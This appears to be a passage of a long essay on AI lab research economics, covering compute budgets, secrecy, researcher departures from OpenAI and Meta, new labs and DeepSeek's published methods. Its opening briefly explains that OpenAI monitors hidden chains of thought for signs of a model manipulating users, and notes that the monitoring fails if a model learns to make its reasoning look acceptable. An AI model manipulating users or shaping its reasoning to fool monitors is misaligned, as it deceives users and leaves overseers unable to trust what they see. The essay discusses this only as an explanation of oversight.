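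In the announcement, OpenAI explains little about how it did this. To repeat the work, a researcher would need to know what the model was trained on, how OpenAI scored the model's attempts and what had failed.

OpenAI also decided to show users only a summary of each chain of thought. One reason was safety: OpenAI wanted to monitor the chains for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if the model hasn't been trained to make its chain look acceptable, and a chain without that training may contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to see. The announcement also cites "competitive advantage". A rival could train its own model on the full chains.

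The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI would hide the chains from ordinary users, but not from outside safety researchers, who could study them without making them less useful for monitoring. The commercial argument applies to anyone who might pass the chains on. Customers complained that they pay for hidden reasoning they can't read, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, calls a "frustrating detail".

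### Why computing power decides which ideas get tested

Researchers can't know whether a new training method works until they test it. Small tests take little computing power but can mislead, because an improvement seen in a small model may disappear in a larger one, and some methods may help only in larger models. Labs therefore repeat promising tests on increasingly large models before they risk using an idea in the final training of their main model. A researcher without enough chips for the larger tests can't show that the idea works.

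Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has $100 million to test ideas in three rounds. It can run 1,000 small tests at $10,000 each, 50 medium ones at $1 million each and two large ones at $20 million each. If its budget falls by half but it must keep both large tests because the next flagship model depends on them, the remaining $10 million could pay for 200 small tests and eight medium ones. That is 84% fewer medium tests than before. The cut would most hurt ideas such as new architectures, which may need a medium test before they can beat a design that thousands of people have spent years improving.

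Experiments compete for chips with the final training of the main model and with customers, who use computing power whenever they ask a chatbot a question. The main model has a release date and customers pay, so experiments are usually the easiest to postpone.

### Where OpenAI's computing power goes

The research group Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running its models and $3 billion on training. It also recorded $1 billion for research, as part of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the research spending at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into about $5 billion for research and development.

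Only about a tenth of this went to the final training of the models OpenAI released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares to the public:

| Company and period | R&D spending on computing | Share for final training of released models |
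|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long training run because of failed jobs and waiting, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

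The OpenAI figure is uncertain, mainly because the documents included forecasts for the end of 2024 and Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of each model. Still, a large error wouldn't change the conclusion. Epoch AI's high estimates for GPT-4.5 are 100,000 chips running for 165 days at $3 an hour each, or about $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Its low estimates come to about $130 million.

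OpenAI therefore had computing power left for experiments in 2024, despite the complaint that flagship models use it all. But most of these experiments may have been product research. If OpenAI spent $50 million testing whether a new data mixture was safe to use in GPT-4.5, for example, that would count as an experiment even though it served a specific product with a release date. Epoch AI's categories don't separate such work from research on an entirely new kind of model, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown that does.

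These figures also help explain the secrecy. If a lab spends nine dollars finding out what works for every dollar it spends on the final run, a competitor that learns what the lab found can skip much of the cost. Denain and Wu therefore expect companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

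### More money for research, but a smaller share

OpenAI's computing budget has grown rapidly since 2024. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D computing in 2025. It later reported that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a total of about $17 billion in 2025. If the figures are comparable, R&D's share of computing spending fell from about three quarters in 2024 to a little over half in 2025, although R&D spending grew by 80%.

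The same accounts therefore support both sides of the argument. OpenAI's researchers as a group had far more computing power than before, but customers used a growing share of the company's total. Whether a single researcher with an unusual idea was better or worse off depends on how many colleagues were competing for chips and how much computing power a convincing test had come to require.

Deadlines may have affected the main models too. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, partly because using more would have taken longer and OpenAI was under strong market pressure.

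In August 2026, a security restriction at OpenAI showed how quickly the company can move chips between models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, after early evidence that the company's model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, staff could run Astra only in more secure research environments from August 7. Over the next week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in these workloads just before the change, and that the total fell by about 2%.

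OpenAI also reports anecdotes of researchers finding other uses for the freed chips. The researchers evidently had other projects waiting, which fits the claim that the flagship displaces some work. But OpenAI doesn't identify the projects, which may have been work on smaller products.

### AI agents and the demand for chips

OpenAI's researchers now also use computing power through AI agents, programs that write code, run experiments and fix errors with little supervision. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The median for October was $2,400 a day, according to a second OpenAI report, published in November and summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days, this would come to $600,000 per researcher, although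 OpenAI's own costs are lower than its prices. The increase is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents.

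As agents speed up coding and analysis, researchers can prepare more experiments than the available chips can run. OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher in August and expects that a shortage of computing power may slow progress more as other obstacles shrink. If so, decisions about who gets chips will matter more than they did when writing code took most of the time.

Agents could still help someone build a first version of an unpopular idea without persuading several colleagues to help, which researchers at PARC had to do. But that person would still need chips for the larger tests. Staff OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' judgement about research. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they examined, although OpenAI's agent Codex helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

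### Why Jerry Tworek left

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and later led its work on reasoning models. He left on January 5, 2026. In a message to colleagues, he said he wanted to "explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI" (The Decoder, *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*).

He explained this in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), where he said the large AI companies had become conservative. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek thinks every major lab is refining the same Transformer technology and most users can't tell the best models apart. Each lab has to keep showing strong results to hold its users and justify what it spends on chips. That pressure makes it hard to defend a project that would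 make the next model worse or do nothing for it.

Tworek also blamed the way labs organise and pay people. Teams have fixed responsibilities, so a project that spans several teams is difficult to start. Pay has become "pretty crazy", and researchers who earn that much don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail.

Tworek named two subjects that he thought deserved more work: new architectures to replace the Transformer, and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data. Current models learn during training and then stay largely fixed, whereas people have no separate period for learning. He considers continual learning one of the last important steps before artificial general intelligence, which he expects by 2029.

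Tworek is objecting here to how labs allocate resources, how soon they want results and how they reward their staff, not to publication rules. These problems would have remained even if OpenAI had let him publish everything.

His point about teams fits the history of the Transformer, which came from people in two Google departments and a university. His point about pay is less certain. Someone who has already made a fortune can risk failure, so high pay should discourage risk mainly while employees would still lose a large sum by leaving. OpenAI has reportedly removed a holding period for new employees' shares, which could make its staff a little bolder, though it more likely did so to compete for recruits.

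The labs may all have chosen the Transformer because nothing else works as well, so their similar choices don't prove that anyone is neglecting a better idea. Finding out would require a serious attempt at the alternatives, and a lab that makes one alone bears the whole cost while its rivals learn from the result. Tworek also praised Anthropic for achieving a great deal through focus, with less computing power and a smaller team. This suggests that concentrating on a few projects can be a good way to build products, even if it leaves less room for exploration.

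### The dispute over OpenAI's direction

The Decoder links Tworek's departure to reported tension among researchers over OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's focus on products and revenue. When the interviewers asked about advertising in ChatGPT, Tworek answered, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models."

OpenAI's leaders describe its research as more patient than this. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said on a podcast that GPT-5.5 was the result of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder. That is a long time in this industry, and it counts against the idea that OpenAI funds only work that produces results within months. But Brockman was describing a flagship model, and a lab can spend years on its main product and still not support research that doesn't contribute to it.

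OpenAI's own account of its research gives some support to Tworek. In its September report, the company describes much of AI research as a process for getting an improvement "into one of our core models". By this description, much of the work is product research, although an improvement to a core model can also be a breakthrough.

### What the reasoning models show

The strongest counterexample to Tworek's argument is o1, a project he worked on himself. OpenAI kept the research secret, calling it Q-Star and then Strawberry. The project aimed to combine a language model with the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls this combination a "holy grail" for many leading labs, so the aim was popular, but nobody knew how to achieve it in general. OpenAI paid for the attempt,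 and it worked. Others soon followed the same approach, which makes o1 a breakthrough by this test. DeepSeek, for example, published its own method four months after OpenAI announced o1.

Secrecy didn't stop OpenAI's own researchers from making the breakthrough, but they benefited from research that other labs had published, including Google's work on the Transformer and DeepMind's methods behind AlphaGo. The case shows that one closed lab can make a breakthrough in a field where much of the earlier work is public, but it isn't evidence about a field in which every lab has been closed for ten years.

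The reasoning models may also have taken little computing power to train by OpenAI's standards. For its spending estimate, Epoch AI assumed that training each one took between 1% and 30% as much computing power as the model it started from. It is unknown how much the earlier experiments used, including the failed ones. If they also used little, the project depended more on a manager's tolerance for uncertainty than on a huge number of chips.

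It is less clear whether the success refutes Tworek's claim that risky work had become difficult at OpenAI. A project that succeeded by 2024 could have started under the earlier, more relaxed conditions. It also built on the Transformer and pursued something many labs wanted, so it fits his claim that they all make similar bets. A better counterexample would be a closed lab that kept funding an unfashionable architecture for several years after 2024. Secrecy makes Tworek's claim difficult to check, partly because such a project could exist without anyone outside the lab knowing.

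OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, but when it announced the model, it revealed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and that more of it kept improving performance. Competitors no longer had to wonder whether to fund the same project.

### The mathematics papers of October 2026

OpenAI still publishes some discoveries. On October 6, 2026, it released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted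 hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Before this, mathematicians could rule out zeros in only a thin, narrowing part of that region. Other researchers published a follow-up paper within days, and four more papers in the release cite the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an earlier AI-generated result, which OpenAI shared in May, had already led to further work in both fields.

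The release contained much less about the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and, according to Leech and colleagues, the prompts for the same ten. It did not explain how it had trained the model, which it was still working to release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers objected to this.

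Mathematicians lose fairly little from the secrecy, because they can check a proof and build on it without knowing how the model found it. They had to do some of that checking after publication. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. AI researchers gain much less from the release, because they learn that such a model is possible, as they did with o1, but not how to build one.

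The choice makes commercial sense. Publishing hundreds of theorems is excellent advertising, and a theorem about prime numbers doesn't help Google or Anthropic win customers. Bell also shared most freely in markets where it couldn't compete.

Producing the results also took few chips away from other work. Leech and colleagues put the cost of each at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If all 4,000 attempts cost about the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or less than 0.01% of OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026. Most of the expense was in training the model, which OpenAI can also use for its products. A researcher who wants to train an unusual architecture at large scale can't justify the expense this way, because most of it comes before anyone knows whether the result will be useful.

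## Meta's FAIR and the new laboratories founded by researchers who left

Meta kept its AI research open for longer than Google or OpenAI did. Its Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) published fairly freely until about September 2025, more than two years after Jeff Dean told Google's researchers to hold back their papers. By then FAIR had lost many well-known researchers and much of its influence inside Meta, so a publication restriction can't explain the early part of its decline.

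Several researchers who left Meta, Google and OpenAI have founded companies that raised a billion dollars or more to pursue their own ideas. Some exploratory research that large labs no longer do may therefore have moved to these companies.

### A laboratory modelled on Bell Labs

In December 2013, Facebook hired Yann LeCun to found FAIR. He had joined Bell Labs in 1988 and developed convolutional neural networks there, which recognise patterns in images. Smith (2025) reports in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that a cheque-reading system based on this work at one point processed 10% to 20% of all US cheques.

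LeCun wanted FAIR to work as Bell Labs had. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he describes the method as hiring the best people, giving them what they need, pointing them in a good direction and leaving them alone. He says managers who steer scientists too closely get only the results they expected.

Open publication helped FAIR hire, because good scientists avoid employers who forbid them to discuss their work. LeCun adds that a research idea may take twenty years to reach a product, if it ever does, and scientists need some recognition sooner. He also thinks they work more carefully when they know reviewers will attack the result.

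His most interesting argument is that publication helps managers, who find it very hard to judge the long-term value of research. They have a reason to look again at a paper if it wins a conference award or collects 200 citations in a few months, or at a free software package their product teams ignored if it becomes popular with "the whole industry except you". If a lab stops publishing, an unusual project loses this outside evidence and must compete for money on the opinions of people inside the company. A publication restriction could therefore change how a lab allocates its resources, even if nobody intends it to.

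LeCun also makes a stronger claim that is harder to defend: that a problem someone solves in secret was probably not very difficult. If every secret success is taken as proof that the problem was easy, no evidence could count against the claim. OpenAI developed o1 in secret, which is at least a partial counterexample.

LeCun's claim that secretive companies struggle to assemble top research groups also looks doubtful now. He says Anthropic has always been closed, yet in Zeki Data's figures it did far better than Meta at attracting and keeping technical staff. High pay and the hope of valuable shares can evidently make up for limits on publishing. Openness may have been a bigger advantage in 2013, when Facebook was new to AI research.

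At first, Facebook also lost little when other companies used its published methods, because it made its money from advertising and didn't sell AI models.

### PyTorch, self-supervised learning and Llama

FAIR's most widely used work is probably PyTorch, a free software library that Facebook released in 2017. A researcher describes a neural network in a few lines of code, and PyTorch works out how each parameter should change during training and runs the calculations on GPUs. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard tool in 2020, so Facebook's spending helped a company that later became its rival. LeCun credits such tools, and the habit of publishing code, with much of how fast the field has progressed.

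FAIR also worked on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting a missing part of its data from the rest, so people don't have to label the examples. LeCun had tried for at least ten years to make this work for video, hoping that a model that could predict what happens next would learn how the physical world behaves. The method instead had its great success with text, in models such as BERT and GPT, a result LeCun did not expect even though he had long argued for self-supervised learning.

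In February 2023 FAIR released the first Llama language models with a paper on how it had trained them. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, but someone soon leaked them publicly. Meta released the weights of later versions more widely, which let start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own models build on Llama.

### How FAIR lost its place at Meta

More than half of the researchers who wrote the first Llama paper left Meta within months of publishing it, according to Smith's profile of LeCun. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-founded Mistral with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind. The Llama researchers had just published their methods in detail, so a ban on publishing can't be why they left.

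Meta moved the later Llama models to a product organisation called GenAI. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun told the Financial Times that FAIR had many new ideas the product teams should have used, but those teams preferred safe and proven ones. He told MIT Technology Review that FAIR had been extremely successful at research, but that Meta had been less successful at turning it into products. Former PARC researchers made much the same complaint about Xerox, and like LeCun, they had an interest in blaming the other side. By 2025 several former employees were telling Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" while Meta favoured its commercial teams.

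Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. It performed worse than expected and trailed models from OpenAI and Google. Meta's published test scores were also misleading, because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. LeCun later admitted that the results were "fudged a little bit". Outsiders noticed almost immediately, which supports his view that publication keeps a lab honest. They could download Llama 4 and test it themselves, which they can't do with a model whose weights are private.

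According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined GenAI. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun now reported to Wang, who he said had no research experience.

The publication restriction came only after all this. The Information reported that FAIR's papers would have to pass an additional internal review before release, and that some members saw this as a loss of freedom. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. The cuts extended beyond FAIR, so the number doesn't measure how much exploratory research Meta gave up. The closing of FAIR's robotics group is a clearer loss, and LeCun calls it a strategic mistake.

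### Meta's reasons

The Information reported that Meta wanted FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. This was reasonable, because after Llama 4 Meta was behind in a market where it planned to spend enormous sums, and its rivals no longer explained their best methods. LeCun accepts that a company has less reason to publish as work gets closer to a product. He also told MIT Technology Review that people at Meta had made their decisions rationally and that there was no point in being upset.

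Llama 4's failure was less clearly a reason to restrict FAIR, because GenAI, a product group, built the model. If LeCun is right that the product teams had ignored FAIR's better ideas, Meta needed to use more of its exploratory research, not do less of it. But LeCun isn't a neutral witness. He considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and he gave these interviews as he was launching a company based on that view. Meta also urgently needed a better language model, and LeCun, its most famous scientist, didn't want to work on one.

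### Why LeCun left

LeCun told colleagues in September 2025 that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist. The Information links this to the new review of papers. The Decoder adds that he was partly reacting to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its superintelligence labs (*Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*). LeCun confirmed his departure on November 18.

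LeCun himself gives more weight to the direction of the research. Meta was concentrating on language models, like its competitors, and he wanted to work on something else. In *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*, Abdullahi quotes LeCun as saying he told Zuckerberg, "I can do this faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta." Zuckerberg answered that they could work together. LeCun would probably have left even if Meta had dropped the new review, because the company would still have put its money and people into language models. Jerry Tworek gave a similar reason for leaving OpenAI a few weeks later.

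Shortly after leaving Meta, LeCun said that OpenAI had gone from very open to very closed, and only that Meta's direction remained to be seen. He said that all the main open AI platforms were Chinese by then.

### What the new companies are trying to do

Journalists call the companies that researchers from the large labs have founded since about 2024 "neolabs". Four of them give an idea of the range:

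| Company | Founder's previous lab | First large funding round | Research bet | Output reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Meta | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Models that learn how the physical world works | Early papers, no product |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Learning by trial and error | No product |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | Google | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Automated experiments | More than 5,000 automated improvement loops |
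| Thinking Machines Lab (Mira Murati) | OpenAI | About $2 billion, July 2025 | Better ways to train and adapt models | Several papers and Tinker, a tool for adapting models |

AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) has moved furthest from what the large labs do. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable. LeCun's alternative, which he developed at Meta, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that describes it in outline. A second part of the system uses the list for one piece to predict the list for a missing or future piece, without generating the missing images.

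LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity without using the positions of individual molecules. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the encoder produces the same list for every video, so the prediction is always right but the system has learned nothing. Researchers have to design the training to prevent this.

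If the model also learns how actions change what happens next, it becomes a world model. A robot could use one to predict the results of several sequences of actions and pick the best. Researchers close to LeCun posted papers in late May 2026 that supported the aim behind JEPA but found current models still brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

Ineffable, in London, is focusing on reinforcement learning, the method that OpenAI used to train o1. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and that three of the colleagues who joined Ineffable in 2026 worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game *StarCraft II*. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as "anti-LLM" (opposed to large language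 models) and says it wants to build "superlearners". The large labs also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, but mostly to improve language models already trained on human text.

Discovery Loop wants AI to propose an experiment, run it, examine the result and try again, with thousands of experiments running at once. It will begin with machine learning and apply the improvements to its own systems. It expects the method to work for "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. That condition leaves out much exploratory research, where a scientist may not know in advance what to measure. A score based on amplification, for example, would have counted against the study of surfaces that led to the transistor. OpenAI is also automating its own research with agents, so Discovery Loop's aim is less unusual than AMI's.

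The figure of more than 5,000 loops comes from EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). It measures activity and doesn't show whether any of the loops found something important. The company is only four months old, so the lack of such evidence doesn't count against it.

### How long the money has to last

LeCun used to say that world models might take about a decade to mature, but AMI's public timetable is shorter. According to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn* (2026), AMI planned to spend its first year entirely on research, begin discussions with corporate partners within one to two years, and have "fairly universal intelligent systems" in three to five years. Even this timetable gives researchers far more time than they would have on a flagship model due in a few months. But if LeCun's earlier estimate was right, AMI will have to raise money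 again before it has the systems it promised.

AMI's billion dollars is also modest by this industry's standards. Spread over five years, it comes to about $206 million a year, for salaries as well as chips. OpenAI spent about 24 times that annual amount on computing for research and development in 2024. AMI can afford many small tests, and eight GPUs were enough to train the Transformer. But it may struggle to pay for the large tests that would convince sceptics that its approach can beat language models.

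New labs have the advantage that they can use most of their chips for research, because they have few or no customers (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). They may still have trouble getting enough chips, since the large companies order so many that suppliers serve them first. Two of the new labs depend on Google. Ineffable made a deal to use its cloud computers, and Google agreed to supply Discovery Loop with computing power for at least its first year, according to GeekWire.

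### What they plan to publish

AMI Labs promises to work with academic researchers through "open publications and open source". VKTR calls the promise notable but expects circumstances to test it. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2015 and kept it for only a few years. AMI plans to sell first to manufacturers, carmakers, and aerospace and drug companies. Until it has something to sell them, publishing does it little harm and helps it recruit. By LeCun's own argument, a lab should publish less as its work gets closer to a product, so the promise will be tested most when AMI has paying customers and a competitor that reads its papers.

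Thinking Machines has released papers and blog posts on training language models more efficiently. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has said almost nothing about what it is building. This fits Sutskever's view that OpenAI was wrong to share so much.

It is too early to judge what Ineffable and Discovery Loop will publish. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, but this legal form doesn't oblige it to share its methods. At Google, Dean was involved both in publishing research and in restricting its publication.

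A researcher who moves from a large lab to a new one may get more time and more freedom to choose problems, but publish no more than before. If the new labs keep their methods secret, exploration continues but outsiders still can't build on it.

### What moved and what did not

AMI continues the research on world models that LeCun began at Meta, and he took some Meta researchers with him. Michael Rabbat, FAIR's former director of research science, runs AMI's work on world models, and Pascale Fung, a former senior director of AI research at Meta, is its chief research and innovation officer. Meta is not an investor, but LeCun has discussed using AMI's technology in Meta's smart glasses, according to The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026).

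Other kinds of exploratory research don't move so easily. In a 2026 GeekWire article, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni listed twelve AI labs worth over a billion dollars each that had no product on general sale. The founders of nearly all of them came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford, and Etzioni wrote that "Investors are pricing CVs, not products." A famous scientist can now raise a billion dollars for an unfashionable idea, perhaps more easily than ever, but an unknown 26-year-old with a better idea probably can't. Such a researcher once depended on a place like FAIR or PARC to pay for a few months of work on it.

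Each new company also has to defend one main idea, while FAIR could support many small projects and drop those that failed. But the companies on Etzioni's list together cover a wide range of areas, including world models, reinforcement learning, new kinds of chips and automated science. This variety makes it more likely that one of them will make a breakthrough, though the benefit would be larger if the founders had trained in more places.

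The large companies also remain interested in this research. Alphabet or one of its funds is among the lead investors in five of the twelve companies, and *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists Alphabet as an investor in Discovery Loop too. If a new lab succeeds, Google collects part of the return without taking chips from Gemini, which may make it easier for Google to stop doing such work itself.

### Will investors be patient?

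By Etzioni's count, the twelve companies had raised almost $30 billion at a combined value of about $127 billion. More than half of the money went to Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus. The other eleven had raised about $13.4 billion between them over several years, less than OpenAI's computing budget for 2025.

Early investors usually hope to make ten times their money. Etzioni calculates that if eleven of the companies fail, the twelfth would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion. He cites several companies that raised huge sums because of who ran them and then disappointed. Magic Leap, which made augmented-reality headsets, spent nine years and $3.5 billion on a product that flopped. Inflection AI raised $1.5 billion, and in 2024 Microsoft hired most of its team.

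OpenAI is the main counterexample. It released ChatGPT seven years after its founding, then reached more than $10 billion in revenue within three years. But it was already selling access to GPT-3 before ChatGPT. Once it succeeded, it published less and used a growing share of its chips to serve customers. Investors looking for the next OpenAI may therefore be funding a company that will eventually put the same pressure on its researchers.

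Etzioni thinks biotechnology is the closest comparison. A drug company may work for ten years and spend a billion dollars before it sells anything, and fewer than one in ten drugs that have not yet entered human trials reach the market. Researchers at Bentley University studied 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, yet the group as a whole created over $100 billion for shareholders. This suggests investors can profit from slow, risky science if the few successes are large enough.

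Biotechnology investors usually pay in stages, though, releasing more money only when a company reaches a scientific goal. The new AI labs got most of their money upfront. Etzioni expects this to cause disappointment, because investors can't stop a failing project early. Upfront funding also has an advantage for exploratory research. A lab with enough money for five years can survive two bad years or change its approach without having to explain a missed goal, as long as it succeeds before the money runs out.

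### Researchers going back

Large labs can also hire back the people who left. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, three early members of Thinking Machines, were returning. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta, which also hired Safe Superintelligence's co-founder Daniel Gross.

A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures from Thinking Machines had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". New labs offer shares that may one day be worth a fortune, but employees of Google or Meta can sometimes sell theirs within months. The researcher also said that some staff at Thinking Machines had been frustrated because they didn't know what product they were building, though the company had since dealt with the problem. Vagueness about products had protected PARC's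 researchers from interference, but some people who joined Thinking Machines apparently wanted a clearer goal.

Of the three who returned to OpenAI, Zoph was to report to Fidji Simo, who ran its products, and the other two were to report to Zoph. None rejoined the research division. Kahn and Goldman suggest that the three may have wanted to do more applied work than Thinking Machines allowed, although Simo may simply have seen a chance to weaken a competitor while it was trying to raise money.

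## DeepSeek: publishing methods while competing at the frontier

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all cited competition as a reason to publish less. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, competes with all three and has published some of its most valuable methods. In January 2025 it described how it trained R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download the model. So competition near the frontier doesn't force a lab to keep its methods secret, though it is less clear that DeepSeek would publish as much if it were in the lead.

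DeepSeek's papers also make it possible to measure follow-on research. Several groups applied R1's published approach to the same starting model and reported scores on the same test, so we can see how quickly they caught up.

### Multi-head latent attention: storing less for each word

With its V2 model in 2024, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which makes a trained model cheaper to run. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token its attention heads need the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. These don't change, so the model stores them in a "KV cache" instead of recomputing them. In the original Transformer, every head in every layer has its own keys and values, so the cache becomes very large in a long conversation.

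With MLA, the model stores a compressed version. It multiplies its internal description of a token, *h*, by one matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, *c*, called the latent. It keeps *c* and uses two more matrices to recover the keys and values for all the heads:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

Training adjusts these matrices along with the rest of the model, so the model learns a compression that loses little of the information its attention heads use. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 128 heads, each with 128 numbers for its key and 128 for its value. Ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576, of which 512 make up the latent and 64 encode the token's position.

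Most labs reduce the cache in a simpler way, by making several heads share one set of keys and values. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compared V3 with two models that do this:

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a text of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |

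The three models also differ in size and number of layers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of MLA. But sharing keys and values makes a model somewhat less accurate, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), while MLA performs at least as well as ordinary attention.

MLA reduces the cost of every request, so DeepSeek could have profited from keeping it secret. It published the method instead, and outsiders began adapting it. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) describes a way to convert other labs' existing models to MLA, and researchers were still extending the method in late 2026. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) applies it to models that run the same layers several times. The paper proposes sharing latents between passes, where each pass would normally store its own.

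### Group relative policy optimisation: grading answers against each other

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler version of the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) method that OpenAI's researchers published in 2017. GRPO reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning needs some way to decide whether an answer was better or worse than expected. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. This uses a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when a model may reverse its reasoning halfway through a long answer. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expected reward. The advantage of answer *i*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages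 it, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

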